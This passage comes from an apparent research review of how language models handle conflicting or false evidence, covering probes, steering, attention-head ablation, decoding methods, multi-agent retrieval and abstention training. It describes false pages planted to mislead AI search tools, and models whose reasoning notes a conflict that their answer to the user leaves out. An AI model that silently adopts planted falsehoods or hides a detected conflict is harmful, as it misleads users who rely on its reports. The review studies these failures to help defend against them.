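Agents required to delegate found the most conflicting pairs but gave the fewest warnings. Most of the conflicts they found but didn't warn about were lost when the workers reported back, because the workers passed on both figures for only 35% of the pairs they had collectively read.

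The system with required workers flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, but 10.0% when different workers had read them. A single agent flagged 22.5% and 18.9% of the same two groups, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Delegation was therefore associated with better detection than a single agent when one worker read both figures, and with worse detection when different workers read them.

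Even when both figures reached the lead agent, it flagged 72% of the conflicts when one worker reported both figures and only 17% when the figures came from different workers. A worker that reports both figures has probably already pointed out the conflict. *PARSER* (2026) describes a related failure in which a lead agent accepted one worker's short, direct answer despite contrary evidence from another.

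The experiment does not show which part of required delegation hurt performance, because it simultaneously forced the lead to delegate, divided the documents and barred the lead from reading them. It also does not show that the middle arrangement did best because it offered optional workers. Under that arrangement, the two GPT models' workers supplied both figures for just 1 of 146 conflicts per model, yet both models scored higher than they did alone. Single agents, which hand nothing off, read both figures half the time but flagged only about one conflict in six, so splitting the work makes an existing weakness worse.

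### Does one planted page represent the open web?

The deference rates in *DRNoise* measure what happens after an agent finds a false page, so the risk to a user also depends on how often agents find one. GPT-5.4 found the planted page in all 100 tasks, whereas Cattan and colleagues identified misinformation in the search results for only 5 of 458 questions. Yu and colleagues, who planted no pages, judged that 10 of 100 reports from one research system and 23 of 100 from another neglected a contradiction or relied too heavily on some sources. These shares are far below the deference rates, but many of the reports may have involved no serious contradiction.

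The benchmark also lacks some of the help usually available on the web. A web page often states the true answer directly, and adding such a page restored most of GPT-5.4's lost accuracy. A model may also know the answer from memory. In the experiment by Rousseau and colleagues, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of one set of questions about Wikipedia topics correctly when every document was false, but accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that models could not answer from memory. A company's internal files resemble the benchmark more closely than the web does, because their facts are obscure and often spread over many records.

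In the noisy version, a page that states the answer directly is always wrong, so distrusting it always helps. But if most such pages on the web are right, an agent that checks each one will run many searches to catch a few errors. A fuller test of verification prompts would include direct statements that are true and measure how much extra work it takes to check them.

Still, an agent can find a false page on a topic that no other page covers. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week. Posts on other topics mostly had no effect, perhaps because other pages already covered them. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026), a journalist describes how a real company's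 fictional website and unreliable AI search answers nearly convinced him that he had missed something major in his reporting. One clue was that the phone numbers listed for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

Shopping scams give a rough idea of how often commercial chatbots retrieve bad pages. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as those impersonating real retailers, appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Scammers have more reason to target shoppers than most other users, so bad pages probably appear in a smaller share of answers to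 other kinds of questions.

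## What measurements inside the models show

Researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, to find out whether it detected a conflict that its answer does not mention. Some methods only read the activations, while others change them and check whether the answer changes too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that changing a component gives evidence about causes, but observing it gives only correlations.

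Both kinds of method need full access to the model, so nearly all of this work uses open models with at most 32 billion parameters. These are much smaller than the strongest models of December 2026.

### Probing for conflicts

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether those activations carry certain information. Yang and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to detect whether the documents in a context conflicted. The probes had to distinguish each sample in ContextConflict from a consistent version, which kept the question but only documents that agreed with each other. For the question about Peter Cusack, for example, the consistent version would keep only the documents about the musician or only those about the rugby player.

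For most of the six types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 (guessing would score 0.5) in the middle to late layers. Probes could detect temporal conflicts and ambiguous names in earlier layers than misinformation and inferential conflicts. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

However, the consistent versions are also shorter, because the researchers made them by removing documents. Temporal samples average about 2.3 documents, so many of their consistent versions probably have only one, and a probe could do well just by detecting a second document. Yang and colleagues do not report a test that controls for length. Length is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the probes stayed near chance on news articles that disagreed through emphasis and choice of facts instead of direct statements, even though the consistent versions of those samples also had fewer documents.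 Probes did much better when each document openly took a side, so the high scores apply mainly to conflicts that are easy to see in the text.

Yang and colleagues also examined the geometry of the activations, treating each input as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They measured how much of the variation between points lay along the ten most important directions. The share was higher for temporal conflicts than for consistent inputs, lower for ambiguous names and differing levels of detail, and about the same for misinformation and inferential conflicts. They conclude that models represent different conflicts in different ways. But a context about both a musician and a rugby player covers more subjects than one about the musician alone, which could spread the points out even if the model never compared the documents.

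### Why a successful probe does not prove use

A probe learns from labels that researchers supply, so it may find information that the model never uses to choose its answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, but stresses that such a probe may still fail to predict the model's behavior. The model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether its output looked plausible.

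*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a case in which information was lost between a model's output scores and its answer. The model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from sabotaged ones with an AUC of 0.96. The model's output scores, which measure how strongly it favors "yes" over "no", also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89.

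Suppose valid conclusions score about 5 and sabotaged ones about 3. The model answers "yes" to any score above zero, so it accepts both, although a cutoff of 4 would separate them. The information needed to tell them apart reaches the final step, but the cutoff is too low to use it. A researcher who didn't check the output scores might conclude that the model's knowledge was hidden deep inside the network.

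A probe can still be useful when the model ignores the information the probe detects. The system that interrupts a model's reasoning when a probe classifies a math problem as unanswerable needs only an accurate probe. But to learn whether a detected conflict affects the answer, researchers have to change the model's activations.

### Steering away from the first document

In ContextConflict's summaries, the first document had the most influence. Yang and colleagues looked for the same bias in the activations. They ran the model once on all the documents together, giving activations *c*, and once on each document alone, giving *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. They took the average of the single-document activations, *μ*, as a neutral point, and measured the lean toward document *i* as

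cosine of the angle between (*c* − *μ*) and (*a*ᵢ − *μ*).

A value of 1 means the combined activations have shifted directly toward that document, and −1 means directly away from it. With two documents, the values are always equal and opposite. In both models, the combined activations shifted toward the first document at every layer, so the bias is already present before the model outputs a word.

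The researchers then tried to correct the lean by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the model writes. They used 20% of the samples to find the average direction from *c* to *μ* and applied it to the rest. They compared it with Context-Aware Steering (CAS), which makes a model rely more on its context as a whole. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and type of conflict | Unchanged | CAS | Steered toward the average |
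|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, temporal | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inferential | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, temporal | 63.2% | 65.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, misinformation | 51.8% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, inferential | 35.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |

Steering is an intervention, so these results show that changing the activations affected the answers. They are weaker evidence that the lean toward the first document caused the errors, because CAS, which isn't designed to balance the documents, produced 15 of the 19 points of improvement on Llama's temporal questions. The direction toward the average also includes every other difference between reading several documents and reading one.

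It is also unclear why using the documents more evenly should help when one of them is false, since the model then needs to favor the true one. The explanation fits the summary results better, because those summaries are meant to be balanced. Steering lowered Llama's balance score on ambiguous names from 41.5 to 30.8, where 0 is perfectly even.

### Memory heads and context heads

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 1,200 of them. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied what these heads do when a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. The researchers set the output of different components to zero, a method called ablation, and measured how the answer changed.

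The researchers concluded that attention heads in the later layers bring competing answers to the point where the model writes its reply. "Memory heads" supply the remembered answer, Paris, and "context heads" supply the prompt's answer, Rome. Removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the average share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

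Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital. The model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the sentence instead of recalling it. A model's memory may therefore help determine which document it copies from.

The results suggesting that developers could control a model by removing a few heads came from one-sentence conflicts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, also tested a coherent paragraph supporting the false capital. Of the four heads whose removal had most increased the probability of the false answer in the one-sentence version, two had the opposite effect when removed in the paragraph version. Removing one of them had raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the single sentence but lowered it by 17 with the paragraph. For the other,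 the change went from +11 to −13.

The starting point could explain part of this reversal, since a model that already strongly favors the false answer has little room to favor it more. But removing the other two heads still raised the false answer's probability by 4 and 8 points, so there was some room.

Edits that helped separately could also work against each other. With the paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, although removing each of the ten alone had helped.

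Li and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model with two layers and one attention head per layer. The second head can either copy an answer from the prompt, using a signal from the first head, or recall a fact. When copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. Removing the first head stops the copying, and the second head then recalls the fact. Removing both heads therefore also stops the recall.

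Their alternative, JuICE, selects attention heads that help in every type of conflict tested. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run, so that one edit doesn't change the signals the next edit was based on. When coherent false paragraphs contradicted six kinds of facts, Gemma-2B gave the true answer 0.2% of the time without intervention, 42% with Jin and colleagues' pruning, and 73% with JuICE. JuICE can also push a model toward the document, but someone has to decide in advance which source to trust.

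A label such as "context head" holds only for the kind of prompt researchers tested it on. An edit that makes a model less likely to adopt a one-sentence falsehood might make it more likely to adopt a well-written one. Developers who edit single heads would have to test each edit on several forms of conflict, and test the edits together.

The depth at which the answers separate seems more stable than the role of any one attention head. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, the capital learned in training and the one given in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The logit lens does not show which components caused the separation, because it only reads activations.

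### Contradictions learned in training

The two conflicting answers can also both come from memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* created such conflicts in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters by training each model on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended. A second copy of each model was trained on only one biography per person.

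Both copies of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grew more certain of their next word at the same rate until about layer 40. The copy with consistent training then became even more certain, while the other became less certain. The remaining three models also showed signs of conflict only in their last few layers.

The researchers then copied the output of one attention layer from the consistently trained model into the conflicted one, a technique called patching, and checked whether the conflicted model switched to the other answer. Because patching changes the computation, it gives causal evidence. Patching the most effective layer switched 67% of the answers in OPT-2.7B and 21% in GPT-2 XL.

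Patching worked less well when the conflict concerned real people and events, switching 30% of answers in OPT-2.7B and 14% in GPT-2 XL. Earlier training may have stored real facts in many places, so that fewer heads support only one of the two answers. Patching 30 selected heads from several layers worked better, switching 35% to 61% of answers about real subjects, depending on the model.

If models had a general mechanism for settling conflicts, the same attention heads should matter for many facts. The researchers looked for heads that ranked among the most influential in at least half of the cases. Patching these heads switched only 3% to 29% of the answers about real subjects. The researchers suggest that separate groups of heads retrieve each answer and that the model gives the answer with the stronger signal. Their search was coarse and covered only attention heads, so a shared mechanism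 could still exist elsewhere in the network.

### One bad example in the prompt

Prompts often include worked examples, and these can contradict each other too. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters examples from which to infer a rule. In one task, most of the examples used an unknown symbol for addition, but one used it for multiplication. The models could not do the task without examples, so they could not have answered from memory.

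A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight examples were right. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time.

Probes found both rules in the early to middle layers, but the logit lens showed no confidence in either until the late layers. In one test, the final probability was 39% for the right rule and 22% for the wrong one, compared with 53% and 0% when all the examples agreed. So the models had registered the correct examples. Jiao and colleagues point out that a probe cannot show when a model uses what it has encoded, so they also removed attention heads.

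Wrong examples affected two groups of attention heads. Some heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, gave certain positions extra attention and changed their output sharply when the example there was wrong. Others, mostly in late layers, lost much of their support for the right rule when one example was corrupted. Removing a few heads from either group often improved accuracy, while removing random heads lowered it. The largest relative improvement was 11%, in Llama-3.2-3B, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 56%. Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

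In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 most influential late heads were the same in a second task that involved learning invented words. Some heads may therefore respond to conflict more generally than the experiment with biographies suggests, although both tasks require a model to infer a rule from examples.

### When a picture contradicts memory

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar pattern appears when the evidence is an image. They showed two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B, pictures of odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence. Without the picture, LLaVA gave "moon" a 78% probability of being the next word after "The wolf is howling at the". With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

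As with text, a few heads in the late layers had the most influence. The 20 heads that most favored the image's answer directed about 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for an average head. The researchers then strengthened the heads that favored memory and weakened those that favored the image. This raised the share of LLaVA's answers that matched ordinary knowledge from 27% to 74%, and the reverse change lowered it to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

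The heads that favored the image did not seem necessary for ordinary vision. When the researchers reduced those heads' attention to the image in a standard object recognition test, accuracy did not change. This makes it more likely that the heads matter specifically when the image and memory disagree. Unlike Li and colleagues, the researchers did not vary the form of the conflict, so it is unclear whether these heads keep their roles when the form changes. The experiment also shows that the researchers could control the models' preferences, but not that they improved the models' judgment, since the picture really does show the sun.

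Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended probing to three vision-language models that write out their reasoning in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*. They again found the strongest signals of conflict in middle to late layers. But in one test the probe missed 47% of the words in passages labeled as conflicting. A language model had labeled those passages by reading the output, so the probe mostly tracked conflicts that were already visible in the text.

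Tang and colleagues also found it far easier to push a model toward the source it already favored than toward the other. Ortu and colleagues shifted models more away from the image, which the models favored, than toward it, though the models had less room to move in that direction. How easily a model can be steered in either direction may therefore depend on the method and the model.

### Clues from larger models

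Outside researchers cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models, but they can compare the written reasoning of some of these models with their answers to the user. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) made this comparison for GPT, Claude, Gemini and two open models, using prompts in which a document contradicted the model's memory. Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict.

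Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Their replies sometimes left out a problem that appeared in their reasoning, as with the models that wrote that information was missing and still answered. But the most common failure was to adopt the document's claim without mentioning a conflict anywhere.

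Every model was also more likely to keep its remembered answer when it flagged the conflict. This is a correlation, and a model with a firmer memory of a fact might be more likely to do both. To find out whether flagging a conflict causes a model to keep its answer, researchers would have to make models flag conflicts and see whether their answers change.

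## Trials of prompts, decoding methods and system designs

Developers can change how a system handles evidence without retraining the model. The easiest way is to reword the prompt. With more computation or more access to the model, they can also change how it picks each word, add a check that decides whether to release an answer, or have several copies of the model read the documents separately. Many of these methods assume that one source deserves more trust than another, and they make answers worse when that assumption is wrong.

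### Instructions to abstain

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked three small open models the same questions with four kinds of context, each containing five passages:

- Supportive: all five passages support the right answer.
- Degraded: three support it, and two are on the topic but lack the answer.
- Missing: all five lack the answer.
- Misleading: one supports a false answer, and the other four lack the answer.

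One question asks who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". In the misleading version, a passage about the singer, Tami Lynn, names Anne Archer instead. Models were supposed to answer when given supportive or degraded passages and abstain when given the other types.

The basic prompt told models to answer only from the passages. A second prompt also told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and a third asked them to reason first about whether the passages did. Two other methods compared the passages with the model's memory. The table gives averages over two sets of questions and the three models, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

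| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason, then abstain | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The instruction to abstain worked when the answer was missing, with no model answering more than 1% of those questions. With a misleading passage, models still answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. With supportive passages, 46% of the answers the instruction suppressed had been right.

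The instruction fails on misleading passages because it covers only whether the context is sufficient, and a sufficient context can be false. Nothing in the other four passages contradicts the false one, and the models could answer only 12% of these questions from memory, so they usually had no way to tell that the passage was false. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on such an instruction to guard against false documents, but weak evidence that models overlook signs of falsehood.

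The last two methods in the table ask the model the question again without any passages, so that it answers from memory. The first abstains if the two answers differ. The second uses a separate program to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and abstains if one does. Both methods keep the original answer if the model has no confident answer from memory.

These checks caught many false passages, but they also rejected true ones that contradicted what a model wrongly remembered. When the passages were supportive, comparing the two answers suppressed half of the right answers that the models had given under the plain instruction, and checking the passages suppressed 31%. Neither check helps a model that remembers nothing relevant. Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of one set of questions from memory, so the checks only reduced how often it answered when given misleading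 passages from 13.6% to 13.0%. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as remedies to deploy.

A more specific instruction can work better if the model can get the evidence needed to follow it. For example, GPT-5.4 did better when it was told to check summaries against individual records, which it could find by searching.

### Amplifying the document

Some developers have the opposite problem, a model that ignores a document it should follow. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, addresses this by changing how the model picks each word. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The method runs the model once with the document and once without it, and combines the logits:

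new score = (1 + *a*) × logit with the document − *a* × logit without it

The number *a* sets the strength, and at zero the model writes as usual. In one example, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an early LLaMA model still answers "Two" from its outdated memory. Suppose the logits are as follows, with *a* set to 1:

| Word | Without the document | With the document | New score |
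|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 | 4 | 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 |
| Three | 2 | 3.5 | 2 × 3.5 − 2 = 5 |

If these were the only two candidates, "Three" would have a probability of 38% under ordinary decoding and 88% under context-aware decoding.

The formula does not depend on whether the document is true. Suppose a document falsely states that Lyon is the capital of France. If "Paris" has the same logits as "Two" and "Lyon" the same as "Three", the method raises the probability of "Lyon" from 38% to 88%.

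Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted name. The answer key uses the substituted name too, so the higher score means the model followed false passages more often. Following the text is more clearly useful in summarization, where the model should rely on the document. On news summaries, context-aware decoding raised the same model's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8.

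Context-aware decoding can also spoil an answer when the document and the model's memory agree. A word with a logit of 6 both with and without the document keeps a score of 6. If the document raises another word's logit from 1 to 4, that word scores 7 and wins, although the first word had the higher logit both times. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a real case in which Llama 3.1 8B had to name a year when the US hockey team won the Olympics. The passage gave 1960, and the model answered correctly under ordinary decoding but replied "not provided" under context-aware decoding.

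### Adjusting the strength

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) changes *a* at every word according to how much the probabilities with and without the document differ. It sets *a* to 0 if the probabilities are identical and to 1 if they have nothing in common. The table shows the effect on Llama 3 8B. TriviaQA contains ordinary trivia questions with unaltered documents.

| Decoding method | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA |
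|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% | 86% |
| Context-aware, *a* = 1 | 78% | 40% |
| AdaCAD | 62% | 83% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage on ordinary questions. But the difference between the probabilities shows only how strongly the document disagrees with the model's memory, not which of them is right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models. Each model was first asked every question in three wordings without a document, to find out what it knew, and then with a true or a false document added.

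When a model knew the answer but the document was false, it answered correctly in 1% to 5% of cases with ordinary decoding and in fewer than 1% with context-aware decoding. The drop is small because the models already followed nearly every false document with ordinary decoding. For instance, all four gave the false answer "Lyon".

Varying the document's weight between 0 (memory alone) and 1 (ordinary decoding) gives better evidence of the tradeoff. When the weight rose from 0 to 0.75, the share of wrong memories that Llama 3 8B corrected rose from 2% to 71%, but the share of right memories it kept when given a false document fell from 92% to 18%. No fixed weight worked well in both cases.

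Some of the errors occur because context-aware decoding exaggerates every preference that the document creates, including preferences about when to stop writing. Llama 3 8B copied a long sentence about pyramids when the answer was just "Sudan", and Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". The test requires an exact match, so both answers count as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues' method compares the model's confidence in its top word with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, the method increases the document's influence, and otherwise it shifts back toward the model's memory. When the document was false, only 16% to 33% of the answers the models had right from memory stayed right with this method. When the document was true, three of the four models corrected 2 to 4 points fewer of their wrong memories, although Jiang and colleagues describe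 the method as harmless in that case. Qwen2.5-7B also fell from 60% to 48% on Natural Questions, whose documents are reliable.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, focus on documents that replace right answers without offering good evidence. One passage about relations between the United States and China mentions an announcement in 1978, and it led Llama to change the date of normalization from 1 January 1979 to 1978. At each word, their method chooses among three options:

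- If the document barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, the method uses the word from memory.
- Otherwise, if the model is confident with the document, it uses that word.
- If neither condition holds, it uses a form of context-aware decoding.

The third option supplied only 1% to 2% of the words, and removing it made almost no difference in a small test. Choosing between memory and the document therefore seems to matter more than amplifying either one. But the choice didn't help much in that test, which used 100 questions of each of four types. Llama 3.1 8B's score on each type was within two points of its score with ordinary decoding. When the passages contained a plausible distraction, it got 31% right, compared with 50% when it had no passage.

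Lee and colleagues released a further version in November 2026. It compares the full prompt with two altered prompts, one that reverses the instruction to use the passage and one that contains an unrelated passage. Across six open models, it raised scores by an average of 7.2 points on passages that supported false answers and 0.8 points on ordinary passages. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that supported false answers but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. The new version takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding. It also makes models more likely to repeat falsehoods, and Lee and colleagues advise developers to check passages from outside sources before using it.

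Instructing the models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their knowledge raised their average NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3, without any change in decoding. The paper's new method raised it further, to 66.8.

All these decoding methods need the model's logits, so, like activation steering, they are mostly limited to open models. Tao and Agrawal found that unhelpful passages sometimes caused GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 to change right answers too, but they could not run their method on those models because OpenAI did not provide the logits.

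### Deciding whether to release an answer

Joren and colleagues leave the answer unchanged and decide afterward whether to show it, an approach called selective generation. It can work with commercial models because it doesn't require their logits.

The system decides whether to answer or abstain using two signals. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the main model rates its confidence in its own answer. To measure confidence in open models, the researchers sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. That would be expensive with a commercial model, so they ask it for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to questions with known answers, uses both signals to estimate the risk of a wrong answer. The system abstains when this risk is above a chosen threshold.

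Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the system withholds the 30 answers that look riskiest. If it judges risk by confidence alone and 20 of the withheld answers are wrong, 50 of the 70 answers it shows are right (71%). If it also uses the sufficiency label and 23 of the withheld answers are wrong, then 53 of the 70 are right (76%). Coverage is 70% in both cases, so the improvement comes from withholding more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

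The combined method raised accuracy among answered questions by 2% to 10%. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on one set of questions when the system answered only those with the lowest estimated risk, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the label did not improve the results. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma was wrong so often that its confidence score alone already identified most of the predictable errors.

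A strict threshold lowers coverage, which might be acceptable for a medical service but not for a brainstorming tool. The developer can adjust the threshold without changing the model, but needs questions with known answers to fit the formula.

The sufficiency label has two weaknesses. The rater processes long contexts in pieces and labels the whole context sufficient if any piece is, so it could miss an answer that depends on facts in two different pieces. A convincing false document can also be labeled sufficient, which could make the system more likely to release a wrong answer. Selective generation is therefore better suited to missing evidence than to misinformation.

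### A separate reader for each document

A system can also have the model read each document separately. MADAM-RAG, released in 2025 by the AdaCAD team, does this by giving each document its own agent. The team also released RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 questions, to test it. Its questions average 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents. Each valid answer appears in one to three documents, and a question can also come with up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant ones. A response is correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

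The question about Michael Jordan's year of birth shows how MADAM-RAG works:

1. Four copies of the same model each read one document. They answer 1963 (the basketball player), 1956 (the professor), 1998 (the player again) and "unknown", and explain why.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the explanations. It recognizes that 1956 refers to a different person, while 1963 and 1998 are rival answers about the player. It reports 1963 and 1956 and gives its reasons.
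3. Each agent rereads its document along with the aggregator's summary, and keeps or changes its answer. The agent that answered 1998 has nothing to support it beyond its own document.
4. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The fourth document gives no birth year, but it states that Jordan won a college championship in 1982, which rules out a birth year of 1998. When documents are read separately, such a clue can be lost if the agent reports only "unknown", so the explanations matter. The aggregator's prompt includes this question and its answer as a worked example, so the case illustrates the procedure but is not evidence that a model can carry it out.

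The next table compares MADAM-RAG with Astute RAG (described below) and with a standard system that puts all the documents in one prompt. Each FaithEval question has one right answer and comes with conflicting documents, while AmbigDocs questions have several valid answers and come with documents that contain no planted falsehoods.

| Test and model | One prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
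| FaithEval, Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
| FaithEval, Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 44.6% | 57.7% |
| FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 34.0% | 38.5% |
| AmbigDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| AmbigDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 39.8% | 52.7% |
| AmbigDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 15.0% | 63.0% |
| RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
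| RAMDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every row, but its advantage over a single prompt shrank to between 2 and 6 points on RAMDocs, where falsehoods and ambiguity occur together. For Llama, the advantage was nine questions out of 500. The best system still failed on about two-thirds of the questions.

Reading the documents separately helped most when they were unevenly divided between two valid answers. As the number of documents giving the first answer rose to three, with only one giving the second, the other systems left out the less common answer more often, while MADAM-RAG's accuracy changed little. Its accuracy did fall as the number of false documents rose from one to three, though it stayed ahead of the other two systems, whose scores dropped by 46%.

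The debate accounts for only part of the gain. On FaithEval, Llama scored 27.3% with a single prompt, 37.8% after one round and 43.1% with up to three rounds, so about two-thirds of the improvement came before any agent had replied to another. With the aggregator, responses also included fewer false answers but left out slightly more of the valid ones.

With five or six documents, three rounds take about 20 model calls instead of one. Separate agents are also poorly suited to questions that require combining facts from different documents. In the *Parasite* example, the agent that reads the director's name does not see his birth year. The aggregator can connect the two only if both agents report facts that do not answer the question on their own. In the legal due-diligence experiment, many conflicts disappeared because workers left out such details.

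### Sorting documents by source

*Astute RAG* (2024) treats the model's memory as one more document. The model first writes what it can about the question from memory, or states that it lacks the information. It labels each passage as coming from memory or retrieval, groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones. It can repeat this step to refine the groups. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable one based on the source, how many passages agree, how thorough they are and its own confidence.

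On the Michael Jordan question, a model that has memorized the player's birth year would group its memory with the 1963 document, which would support rejecting 1998. But a method that picks one group would also leave out the professor. Wang and colleagues changed the final prompt to ask for all correct answers, yet Astute RAG still did worse than a single prompt on AmbigDocs for all three models. Without documents, these models fully answered only 1% to 4% of the AmbigDocs questions, so their memory may have added little beyond one familiar answer.

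Astute RAG did better than a single prompt on FaithEval, where only one answer is right. *Astute RAG* reports gains over other methods across different levels of search quality. The method's use of the model's memory should help most with well-known facts. With obscure facts, it has to rely more on agreement between documents, which is misleading if the documents were copied from one another.

### Would a vote do as well?

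A simpler design would have each agent answer from one document, then count the answers as votes, with no debate. Wang and colleagues did not test this design, so their results can't show whether MADAM-RAG is better than voting. They also did not compare MADAM-RAG with a single prompt run 20 times, which would use a similar number of calls.

Voting would not work on some RAMDocs questions, such as the one about Michael Jordan, where each of the three years gets one vote. No vote cutoff would work in general either, because a valid answer can appear in one document and a false one in two. The aggregator can do better only because it can detect from the text that two answers refer to different people.

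For questions with one right answer, a vote might give much of the benefit of debate with less computation, provided that the documents are independent and mostly right. Berti-Equille's experiment with copied systems showed how a majority can mislead when those conditions aren't met. A useful trial would keep the separate readers and compare three ways of combining their answers: a vote, one pass by an aggregator, and the full debate.

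It is also uncertain how much separate readers would help the models of late 2026, because the MADAM-RAG experiments tested only three models, all from 2024 and none of them reasoning models. A reasoning model can compare documents in its own chain of thought, which might make the extra agents unnecessary. XoT, which also has a model develop each answer before choosing, gave two reasoning models little or no overall benefit on questions that either source could answer. However, newer models still favor repeated claims and leave out valid answers, which are the problems separate reading is meant to reduce.

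## Trials of training methods

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, or to choose between sources that disagree. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning (RL), so their effects depend heavily on which responses earn points. Most of the trained models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and none had more than 32 billion.

### Paying for abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a two-way and a three-way reward. Both give 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the two-way reward also gives −1 for abstaining, such as by saying "I don't know", while the three-way reward gives 0. Both versions used GRPO, which compares attempts within a group.

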